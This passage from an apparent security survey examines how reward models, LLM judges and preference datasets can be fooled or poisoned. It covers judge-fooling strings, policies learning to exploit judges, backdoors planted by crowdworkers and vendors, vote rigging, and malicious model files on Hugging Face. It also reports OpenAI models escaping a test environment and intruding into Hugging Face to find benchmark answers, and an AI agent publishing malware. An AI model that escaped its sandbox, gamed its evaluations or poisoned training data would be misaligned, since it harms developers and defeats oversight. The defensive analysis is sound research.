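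Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched automatically for short, natural-looking strings with the same effect. They tested sets of these strings on six general-purpose judges, using each string in place of an answer. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, more than 90 per cent of questions had at least one string in the set that fooled the judge. A set could contain hundreds of strings, and the median success rate for a single string was 30 per cent. The strings were less effective when added to a complete but wrong solution, which is closer to what a policy would write. In that test, they fooled one specialised judge, Omni-Judge, 58 per cent of the time, Llama-3.2-3B 27.5 per cent, and the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23 per cent.

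Policies can learn to exploit such weaknesses on their own. With an unmodified Qwen3-30B judge, five of ten training runs on one maths dataset and three of ten on another collapsed into exploiting it. None did after Li and colleagues trained the judge on examples of the attack. In an even simpler fix, Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong answers, to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The new judge rejected almost all of the near-empty answers. Li and colleagues' larger sets of strings later fooled it on 2 to 10 per cent of questions, so the fix generalised fairly well.

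The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how extra characters inside words, or a few emojis, can also change a judge's verdict on harmful text. Judges become more lenient when the context signals what is at stake, according to *Context Over Content* (2026). *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites tests in which a model that always gave the same output did surprisingly well on some judge-scored benchmarks. Since such flaws are common, a publisher who left one in a judge on purpose could plausibly call it an accident.

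### When a flawed judge labels a dataset

A compromised judge can keep influencing new models after everyone has stopped using it. If a team publishes preference pairs labeled by the judge, others can still train new models on those labels even if the provider later repairs the judge. The dataset's page may name the judge, but it probably won't include the version or the judge's hidden instructions.

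Suppose that in 300 of 100,000 pairs, the main difference is whether an answer praises a certain company. A judge with a planted preference for that praise would favour it in all 300 pairs, with no honest labels to offset the bias. At most 0.3 per cent of the labels would be wrong. Wu and colleagues needed to flip only 0.3 per cent of labels to control a reward model's score for one response.

Some flaws don't survive this step. Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted half of the near-empty answers, had labelled the 160,000 examples that Zhao and colleagues started from. Yet an earlier 7-billion-parameter judge trained on those labels accepted only 0.1 per cent of the near-empty answers on the same benchmark, and at most about 11 per cent on another. This is probably because the labelled answers were mostly real attempts, so Qwen's weakness rarely affected a label. By the same logic, a judge with a backdoor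 would pass it on only if the trigger appeared in the data it labelled, while a judge that generally preferred a brand could pass that preference on whenever the data mentioned the brand.

### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Subliminal learning complicates that reasoning, because a model can pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. In their set-up, as summarised in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model told to love cats continues number sequences, and a student model trained only on those numbers sometimes starts naming the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, and other researchers found it in Gemma-3-4B.

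The teacher and the student generally have to share a base model. One explanation is that instructions to love cats also slightly shift which numbers the teacher chooses, in a way that depends on its weights. A student with the same starting weights can match that shift by becoming more like the teacher, which includes picking up its love of cats. In a student with different weights, the same numbers have no such link to cats. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

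Preference labels can carry such a trait too. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had a neutral Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the model, with instructions to love a certain animal, acted as the judge. The researchers calculated how much more likely each sequence became under those instructions:

$$\Delta s = \log p_{\text{biased}}(\text{sequence}) - \log p_{\text{neutral}}(\text{sequence})$$

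The sequence with the highest $\Delta s$ became the chosen response and the one with the lowest the rejected response. The student saw no text written by the biased judge, and each label carried one bit of information.

After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 on the paper's scale, relative to a control. Swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9. When a biased teacher wrote the numbers itself, the preference rose by 6.5. The effect was weakest for pandas, and in some cases a second round of labelling and training strengthened it. But the experiment subtracted the neutral score, which isolates the bias far more cleanly than an ordinary judge would. Magistrali and colleagues had also run only preliminary tests with judges that write out their verdicts, as most hosted judges do.

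In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) removed that subtraction and used the judge's whole score as the reward in GRPO. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote numbers or invented words, and each judge was the same model as its student, with a planted preference for one animal. Of 48 settings, 17 showed a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the ratio between the probabilities of two animal names by about 7 per cent, and they rarely changed the student's answers. When both students in a comparison received the average of the two judges' scores, the effect disappeared.

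Judges that preferred rude or harsh answers also passed that preference on to the student in some settings, but changed its implied choices by at most one percentage point. None of the 46 usable settings with a judge from another model family showed reliable transfer, and neither did any of the 16 tests with larger judges, including some from the student's own family. Kim and Choi found that these judges' scores still reflected the planted preference, but favoured different strings from those that would have moved the student. Grading a policy with a judge built on a different base model should therefore reduce this particular risk.

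Real preference data may not offer the same protection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) uses a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects existing pairs without changing their text. A 1-billion-parameter model selected 25,000 pairs from 740,000 in a public preference dataset to make a student more sycophantic or misaligned. Although Aden-Ali and colleagues had found that such pairs look unrelated to the trait, DPO on them strengthened the trait more than DPO on a random selection, including in student models with a different base. A plausible explanation is that ordinary sentences, unlike strings of numbers, share features that many models treat alike.

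The publisher of a scoring model might therefore be able to plant a trait in datasets that others filter with it, just by influencing which honest pairs are kept.

### Values inherited from the base model

Ordinary reward models also have preferences that nobody intended. In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues used ten leading open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer ranked the answers quite differently. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 put variations of "love" near the top, while the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model's lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model's were mostly fragments of computer code.

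Words for gay people, Black people and Jews also received very low scores. Christian and colleagues suggest that safety training is responsible. If such words appear mainly in hateful responses, which annotators reject, a reward model may learn to penalise the words themselves. A policy trained on those scores could then avoid mentioning these groups at all. Many of the models also scored common words higher, even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were.

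Earlier work had found that reward models could miss distinctions that people usually notice. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) took pairs of similar questions with different answers and checked whether a reward model matched each answer to its question. LLaMA-7B reward models chose the right answer 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing, while people did so 83 per cent of the time. Policies trained with a more consistent reward model gave more useful responses.

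The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came largely from the base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the ten reward models on 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in this way before any reward training.

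To see whether training removes the difference, the researchers built new reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With Skywork's corrected dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped closing. With another dataset, the two models became close after roughly 100,000 pairs, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. A large gap also remained in another developer's models after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

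Someone who downloads a reward model therefore gets some of its base model's values, whatever the preference data contained. Nobody tampered with a base model in these experiments, but if an accidental bias can survive that much preference training, a planted one might too.

### When several reward models agree

Developers sometimes check one scoring model against another. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. If two models each misrank a share $p$ of pairs, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong about a pair is

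$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 per cent of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of pairs, and when they agree, they are wrong only 1.2 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of pairs, and when they agree, they are wrong 6 per cent of the time, which removes most of the benefit of using a second model.

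In the 2025 study, the choice of base model alone explained about 27 per cent of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked words. A model's position on RewardBench explained much more, and the two together accounted for 80 per cent. Reward models may therefore agree partly because developers select them on the same benchmark. Shared training data may also contribute, since several of the ten models had trained on Skywork's pairs.

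Two reward models built on the same base model can easily agree because both inherited the same preference. They can also share weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Li and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to find strings that also worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model. With the strings, the larger model gave at least 4 out of 5 to 81 per cent of bad responses, compared with 38 per cent without them.

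A second model with a different base and different training data is a better check, but the two can still share a flaw. Near-empty answers fooled judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Disagreement between models is often more useful than agreement because it identifies specific responses for a person to read. But a backdoor in only one of the models will cause them to disagree only on inputs that contain the trigger.

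## Crowdworkers, data vendors and user feedback as entry points

The publisher of a reward model chooses all of its training data, but an attacker who relies on corrupted labels must first get them into someone else's dataset. Researchers skipped that step in the poisoning experiments by editing the files themselves. Whether an outsider could get such labels into a dataset depends on how developers assign and check annotation work, and whether they also train on ratings from the public.

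### Could one worker supply enough labels?

Rando and Tramèr had to poison 212 preference pairs (0.5 per cent) in the harmless half of HH-RLHF to corrupt a reward model, and about 2,100 (5 per cent) for the backdoor to persist through PPO. That half of the dataset contains roughly 42,500 pairs.

Anthropic published some details of who did the original work. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say that roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80 per cent of the data when they reviewed their workforce. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, cover only the "red-team" conversations, in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. There, about 50 of some 300 workers produced 80 per cent of the attempts. The second figure suits the harmless subset better,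 because Anthropic gave red-team tasks mainly to a larger general pool of workers. (It is still an approximation, since it includes conversations with models that did not contribute to this subset.)

If the subset follows that pattern, the 50 busiest workers supplied about 34,000 pairs, and each averaged 680, or 1.6 per cent of the total. The other 274 averaged 31 pairs. The time needed can be estimated from the 17,739 conversations that Ganguli and colleagues count with the model that supplied the harmlessness training data. That is about 2.4 pairs per conversation, and workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour.

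| Poison rate | Pairs | Busy workers needed, if every pair is false | Occasional workers needed | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 212 | 0.3 | 7 | 9 hours |
| 2% | 850 | 1.3 | 27 | 36 hours |
| 5% | 2,125 | 3.1 | 69 | 90 hours |

One busy worker could have corrupted the reward model by falsifying less than a third of their labels. At Anthropic's rates of $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, those labels would have earned the worker about $150. Rando and Tramèr suggest that poisoning 5 per cent of the data might be impractical in real scenarios. For this dataset, it would have taken three busy workers acting together, or one person with several accounts and a few weeks to spare. That is much harder, but not absurd. If the 20-worker figure applied instead, each busy worker would have supplied an average of 4 per cent of the data.

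With ten times as many pairs and ten times as many workers, each worker's share of the data falls to a tenth of its previous size, so the same attack needs ten times as many people.

The labelling interface also affects what a malicious annotator can do. Anthropic's workers could mark how strongly they preferred a response, and Bai and colleagues dropped only the comparisons with the weakest preference, so an attacker could avoid the filter by marking a stronger one. Later in the project, some workers could edit a model's response, and the edited version then counted as better than the original. An annotator with that option can write both the prompt and the chosen response, which the usual threat model rules out. Bai and colleagues estimate that the option affected less than 10 per cent of the data from that phase.

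### What the usual checks would catch

Bai and colleagues describe the standard way to check labels. Researchers carefully label a small "golden" set and mix some of its questions into every worker's ordinary tasks. They also give some tasks to more than one worker. They then compare each worker's answers with the golden labels and with the other workers' answers.

Known-answer questions are good at catching workers who click at random. But researchers write them in advance, so they don't contain a trigger an attacker has invented. An attacker who mislabels only prompts containing that trigger can therefore answer every known question correctly. If the trigger is instead an ordinary feature that appears in 2 per cent of prompts, an attacker who answers 50 known questions has a 36 per cent chance ($0.98^{50}$) of never seeing it, and one wrong answer would look like an honest mistake.

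Agreement scores do not reliably identify malicious crowdworkers because honest workers often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63 per cent of comparisons. Suppose honest workers agree with one another at the same rate, and a malicious worker flips 212 of their 680 labels. Agreement on the flipped pairs would be 37 per cent, which would lower the worker's overall score to about 55 per cent. If a second person labels a tenth of the pairs, that score is based on 68 comparisons and has a standard error of about 6 points. Around four of 50 honest workers would score as low by chance. An attacker who flipped only the clearest cases would be easier to detect, since honest workers rarely disagree about those.

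Bai and colleagues found agreement misleading for another reason. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, the workers who often chose difficult topics for their own conversations tended to get lower agreement scores. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge whether red-team attempts had succeeded, and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and never rose above 0.55, even when they reduced the ratings to yes or no.

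**Having several raters label every pair** is a much stronger check. Suppose the attacker writes a triggered prompt and is one of three people who label it. The false label wins only if at least one of the two honest raters also picks the harmful response. If each does so a quarter of the time, the attacker wins 44 per cent of the votes, or about 93 of 212 pairs. By the margin formula, the attack weakens the reward model's preference for the harmless response when the trigger is present, but does not reverse it, leaving a margin of $\ln(119/93)$, or 0.25. Labelling costs three times as much, however, so projects often use several raters for only part of the data.

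Separating prompt writers from raters may give the most protection for the effort. If an attacker writes 1.6 per cent of the prompts and rates 1.6 per cent of the pairs, and the project assigns prompts to raters at random, the attacker labels their own prompts in only about 11 of 42,500 pairs. Honest raters label the other 669 triggered prompts, which teaches the reward model to ignore the trigger. Separation doesn't help if the trigger is a common word or topic, because other people's prompts will also contain it. It also rules out the live conversations that Anthropic wanted, where the worker picks a response and continues from there.

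Anthropic used none of these as a filter. Bai and colleagues instead spot-checked workers' writing, expecting good writers to be good judges too, and gave the best ones regular work. That would favour a patient attacker who writes well. The checks did find poor work. Ganguli and colleagues describe workers who reused one template with different words filled in, because the platform paid by the task. An attacker's repeated use of an odd phrase could therefore be mistaken for ordinary corner-cutting.

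### Workers who ask a chatbot

All these checks assume that each label is a separate human judgment. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West tested a similar assumption in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke data and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and chatbots have become far more common since. It also did not measure preference labelling, where language model use would be harder to detect because choosing A or B leaves no text to analyse.

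A worker who pastes both responses into a chatbot is using it as a judge model without the developer's knowledge. The dataset will be described as human preferences, but its labels will carry the chatbot's biases. If three raters consult the same chatbot, their votes are effectively one judgment. The chatbot will also correctly answer most of the known-answer questions used to check raters. Some projects deliberately show annotators an AI suggestion, and the slides of *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a class for survey researchers, warn that this can introduce automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

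### Data vendors

Many developers never deal with annotators directly and instead buy labels through companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Prolific. The same slides describe these companies as fast and cheap, with variable quality and training. An insider at a vendor, or an intruder with access to its files, could use a short script to change labels after every check on the annotators was complete, so producing 212 false labels wouldn't take nine hours.

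The customer would have trouble noticing the poisoning. If it relabelled 1,000 random pairs from a delivery with a 0.5 per cent poison rate, it would expect to find five poisoned pairs and, at Anthropic's agreement rate, about 370 honest disagreements.

In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept project documents for customers including Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Like the other best-known vendor failures so far, this confidentiality failure was not an attack on labels. It still matters for poisoning because an attacker can learn from labelling instructions what the customer's reviewers look for.

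Another report that month did concern the labels. According to internal documents obtained by Inc., contractors on a Scale AI project for Google had submitted gibberish, wrong information and chatbot-written text. Scale said it had safeguards to remove such work before it reached customers. These contractors seem to have wanted easy money, and spam is much easier to catch than a few hundred plausible labels from an attacker. But if they could get onto the project, a careful attacker probably could too.

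In spring 2026 Mercor, which hires specialists to write and grade training data, told TechCrunch that it had been hit through a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting software to language models. The concern was stolen data, but the incident also shows that a vendor can be exposed through its own suppliers. An intruder who can copy files can't necessarily change them, so a customer would want to know which kind of access the intruder had, and would need a trusted earlier copy of its data to check for changes.

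### Thumbs up, thumbs down

Developers can also collect preferences from the people who use their products. In May 2025 OpenAI said that a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. People tend to like agreement, so the ratings had this effect without any attack. Rando and Tramèr warned in 2023 that curating preference data would get harder if developers automatically used feedback from millions of untrusted users.

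A user has less control than a paid annotator in one respect, because most interfaces show a single response and the user can only approve or disapprove of it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this limit. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the response if it gives the false one and downvotes it if it gives the true one. The model still writes every response, but the random choice makes the false statement common enough to reinforce while leaving room for training to make it more common.

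Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-β, with UltraFeedback standing in for feedback from honest users. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, using Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single ratings rather than pairs. One aim was to make the model treat a nonexistent animal as real. In a two-option test, it chose the false description 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent after. When the attacker also included the question that later users would ask, the figure was 65 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

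Clean data gave little protection. For false financial news, the model chose the attacker's version 34 per cent of the time without poisoning and 73 per cent of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. One person can produce 100 ratings in an afternoon. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. This fits the margin formula, since almost nothing in UltraFeedback contradicts the false story.

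The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words:

| Planted behaviour | Two-option test | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% → 65% | Little or no effect in sets of up to 5,000 examples, even with 40% poisoned |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | Little or no effect in sets of up to 5,000 examples, even with 40% poisoned |
| Insecure code | 53% after the attack | 60% after the attack |

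In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the model gave the planted answer 16 per cent of the time. It is evidently much easier to train a model to recognise a false statement on a list than to produce it on its own. The insecure code result is more worrying. The attacker wanted the model to switch off a standard security check when connecting to a website. The model could already write such code, so training only had to make it the default.

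Hillel and colleagues also report that DPO produced comparable effects, but their DPO figures, 11 per cent on the two-option test and 5 per cent in open answers, are far below those for KTO. The trained models had only 7 billion parameters. The researchers tried the first step on GPT-5, which gave the false statement 43 per cent of the time, but couldn't train it on the ratings. Commercial developers may also filter feedback in ways that outsiders can't test. An obvious filter would work against this attack, because the false statement appears word for word in the user's prompt.

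### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. It ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity.

To rig the Chatbot Arena ranking, an attacker first has to work out which model wrote which response. The simplest plan is then to vote for the target model whenever it appears. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, note that with over 190 models, the target appears in only about 1 per cent of comparisons, and moving up one place can take more than 10,000 votes. They therefore tried voting strategically in every comparison. The models' scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival can lift the target past it even when the target isn't in the comparison.

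In offline tests on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of rigged votes could improve a model's rank. With 20,000 rigged votes and knowledge of which model wrote each response, the strategic method raised the target by about ten places and the simple one by about four. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where a classifier had to guess which model wrote each response, the average gain was three to five places.

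*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that altering the ranking takes roughly a thousand votes. That figure includes only votes in comparisons where the attacker thinks the target is present, while Min and colleagues' estimate includes every comparison the attacker has to go through.

The second team worked with the site's developers on countermeasures, and at the time of writing the site was adding a login and the bot test reCAPTCHA, which make each vote more expensive. Detecting rigged votes afterwards is less reliable. Min and colleagues found that a statistical test for unusual voters caught their best method, but when the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes normally, detection fell to 20 per cent and the attack lost less than 15 per cent of its effect. When they discarded votes in which a strong favourite lost, the attack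 still gained six or seven places.

Votes that rig a leaderboard would have little effect on a reward model trained on the same data. The ranking reduces each model to one number, so a thousand votes can move a model past a close rival, but they make up only 0.06 per cent of a dataset of 1.7 million votes. The rigged votes were also cast according to which model wrote each answer rather than what the answer said, so the reward model would at most learn a slight preference for the promoted model's style.

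However, developers do train on votes of this kind, as NVIDIA did for the reward model behind Nemotron 3 Nano. Visitors write the prompt and choose the winner, just as Anthropic's workers did, so an attacker could put a trigger in the prompts and vote for whichever answer was harmful, regardless of which model wrote it. At a poison rate of 0.5 per cent, a set of 100,000 votes would need 500 such votes. Logins and bot checks would slow this attacker down too, but a filter that looks for surprising winners would miss most of the poisoned votes, because the harmful answer would often come from the model expected to win.

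## Model hubs: malicious files, hijacked names, signatures and provenance records

Anyone with an account on a model hub can publish a preference dataset or a reward model, and a stranger can start training with it the same day. Annotators and voters have less direct access, because whoever assembles the dataset has to accept their labels first.

A reward model or preference dataset downloaded from a hub may contain code that attacks the computer, usually to steal passwords or take control of the machine. It may also load normally but contain labels or weights that teach a policy bad behaviour. Hubs and security companies have worked mostly on malicious code, and nearly all known incidents involve it.

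Malicious code that runs on a training server can also corrupt training. It can reach whatever the server can, including the labels and the reward model, so an attacker could change them there without poisoning any public dataset. Nobody has reported this happening in the incidents below.

### Code inside a model download

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main library for training neural networks, long used it by default. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out in order as it loads the file. Some of these instructions import a function and call it. A normal file uses them to rebuild the weights, but a malicious reward model file can use them to run any command on a developer's machine during loading, before the model scores any responses.

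Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to remove this risk. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the raw numbers. It contains no instructions, so loading it can't run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page. The format also limits the header to 100 MB so that a malformed file can't exhaust the computer's memory.

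Pickle files are still common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads each in March 2025 and found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle files.

By default, newer versions of PyTorch call only functions on a short approved list when loading a model. This blocks the usual attacks, but it also blocks some harmless models. Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4 per cent had at least one model that the restricted loader would not open. Kellas and colleagues found that some library maintainers had switched the protection off to keep such models working.

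Besides weights, a model repository can include Python code for unusual designs that the standard libraries don't support. Reward models are a likely case, since an output layer that combines several ratings into one score may need custom code. Hugging Face's transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. A developer who turns it on runs the publisher's code, and storing the weights as safetensors doesn't prevent this. According to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026), adoption of such safeguards remains low because of compatibility concerns.

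The safeguard can also fail. In July, Zafran Security described three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image generators with about seven million downloads a month (Mascellino, 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*). The library checked for custom code and loaded it at different points, so a crafted repository could pass the check and still run its own program. To exploit one of the flaws, an attacker had to change a file in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two requests.

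Hugging Face had fixed the three flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May, so by July only users who hadn't updated were exposed. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team acknowledged. This flaw is more relevant to reward models because developers commonly load text reward models through transformers.

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the text a model receives, for example by marking where each speaker's turn begins. Software usually runs the template in a restricted environment, so it can't easily attack the computer directly. But a malicious template can add instructions that the user never sees, changing the model's behavior without changing its weights.

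Reward models that score conversations typically use a template too. A tampered template could add text that raises or lowers the scores, and a developer who inspected only the weights would miss the change. No one has reported such an attack on a reward model, but it seems feasible given how easily researchers have found short strings that inflate a judge model's scores.

### Reused and imitated names

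A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and scripts normally fetch the model by that address. If the owner deletes the account and somebody else registers the name, the new owner can upload a different model to the old address. Scripts that still use the address would then download the new model without an error. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described this attack in 2025 as model namespace reuse. Old reward models may be particularly exposed because people keep using them after their makers have moved on.

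An attacker can also choose a name that looks legitimate. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, May 2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under an account called Open-OSS. The attacker had copied the original description almost word for word and added a file that installed password-stealing software on Windows. When Hugging Face removed the repository, it was among the most popular on the site and its counter showed more than 200,000 downloads, so a high download count is poor evidence that a model is genuine.

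### The July intrusion at Hugging Face

The most serious hub incident of 2026 began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an intruder had entered its production systems through the servers that process uploaded datasets. The dataset made one of these servers run code in two ways, through a custom loading script and through a configuration file that the server processed as a template. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters.

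The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a restricted test environment. They were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July and OpenAI's admission to 21 July.

Hugging Face confirmed unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users run on the site), and it verified that its own software packages and container images were clean. The first finding is weaker than the second because it doesn't imply that anyone checked every public file. Tampering is unlikely, though, because the models behind the intrusion were apparently trying to read answers and had no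 reason to alter other people's training data.

An intruder on the hub with different aims might have tried to change a popular preference dataset under its maker's name. Developers would have had no reason to distrust the new version, and the hub's malware scanners do not check for wrong labels.

### Malicious models found in 2026

On 26 November a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers.

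Two of the models carried a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of the machine. The program was stored after the last block of weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF models never reads. The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file, because it requires the declared weights to fill the file exactly. On the day of the scan, the attacker changed both models' chat templates so that every answer began with a command that would unpack and start the program. The other three models' templates contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

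Faisal (2026) says in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that Hugging Face then disabled the five models, but one copy was still available on Ollama, another download site. The number of victims is uncertain because a downloader would have had to run the command or give an agent access to the machine.

The count of five covers only malicious GGUF models and can't be the total for the hub. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) found 41 malicious models, mostly in pickle and related formats, among 105,000 that users uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. That sample was about one-thirtieth the size of the one that produced the count of five. The researchers' system, ModelShield, loads and runs each model in isolation and records what it does to the computer. By 19 August they had scanned another 224,164 models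 and found 105 more malicious ones. The rate in both periods was four or five in every 10,000 models.

The study describes only two of the first 41 as real-world malware, so many of the others may have been tests or demonstrations. One gave the attacker remote access to any machine that loaded it. It stayed on the hub for three days without a warning, and its download counter reached 108. The study found no malicious models among 30,000 on ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, two other hubs.

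ModelShield misses code that doesn't run during the test. On a subset of 10,000 models, the researchers also ran several other scanners and checked every alarm by hand. They confirmed eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught. The full sample therefore probably contains more than 41 malicious models, but eight cases are too few to estimate how many more.

The security company JFrog described another campaign in November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys. The agent tried custom loading code, pickle files and a malicious template in the same repository. It infected its own machine first, and the stolen data it uploaded included its own keys.

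Five hours later, the same account published a second model. It had no weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of another victim.

### What the hub's scanners check

Hugging Face scans every file with the open-source antivirus program ClamAV each time a user changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Cisco provides this service with an updated version of ClamAV. ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, so the hub runs a second check, described on its *Pickle Scanning* page. This check lists the functions a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face warns that this check isn't foolproof.

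The hub also displays scan results from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI. JFrog's scanner checks whether any code in a model file is harmful, because such code is often innocent, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. Hugging Face says that Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, catches attacks in pickle, Keras and other formats. A clean result from one scanner doesn't guarantee a clean result from another. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that the company's product may flag a model that the hub labels safe, or the reverse.

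Ali and Case tested their 41 malicious models with four scanners that don't execute the models they check. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for its pickle check, detected 56 per cent. The others detected 29, 80 and 93 per cent. ModelShield had found all 41 in the first place, so the figures are better for comparing the four scanners than for estimating how much malware each would catch overall.

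Stricter scanners flag more harmless models. On the subset of 10,000 models, the four scanners together flagged 565, of which only the eight were malicious. A hub that blocked every flagged model would have removed about 70 harmless ones for each malicious one.

All of these scanners look for harmful code. Suppose an attacker swaps the chosen and rejected responses in 212 pairs of a preference dataset. The text is the same as before, and only the position of some responses has changed. A backdoored reward model in safetensors format is likewise a valid file of numbers. Neither gives a malware scanner anything to detect, so a clean badge is no evidence about the labels or about what a model has learned. (Searching weights for learned backdoors is a separate research problem.)

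### No confirmed case of poisoned preferences

No public report confirms a poisoned preference dataset or a backdoored reward model in the wild, though the wording of some reports could suggest otherwise. The "malicious dataset" of July attacked the software that opened it. In April, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) described a criminal operation that used private Hugging Face datasets to store stolen files.

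Uncensored models are a different case because their publishers generally advertise that they have removed the safety training, so a downloader knows what to expect. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hub had more than 6,500 such models in July.

The five GGUF models are the nearest known cases because their templates changed the models' output. But the changes were in readable text outside the weights, and they were meant to get malware onto a computer.

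This is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack. The large scans looked for malware in model repositories and would have missed a poisoned dataset. Poisoned labels produce no unusual network traffic or stolen passwords. Even the accidental scoring error in UltraFeedback went unreported for about two months.

There is also reason to think such attacks are rare. A thief can use a stolen password the same day, whereas someone who poisons a dataset has to wait for a developer to train on it. The lack of known cases could mean that few people have tried, but also that several have succeeded unnoticed.

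### Pinned revisions and hashes

Several tools help a developer establish where a file came from and whether it has changed, but each verifies less than it may appear to.

Every change to a Hugging Face repository creates a new revision with its own identifier, and scripts fetch the latest revision by default. If a team tests a reward model in March and plans to use it all year, it can pin the March identifier so that its scripts fetch the same files each time, whatever the publisher uploads later.

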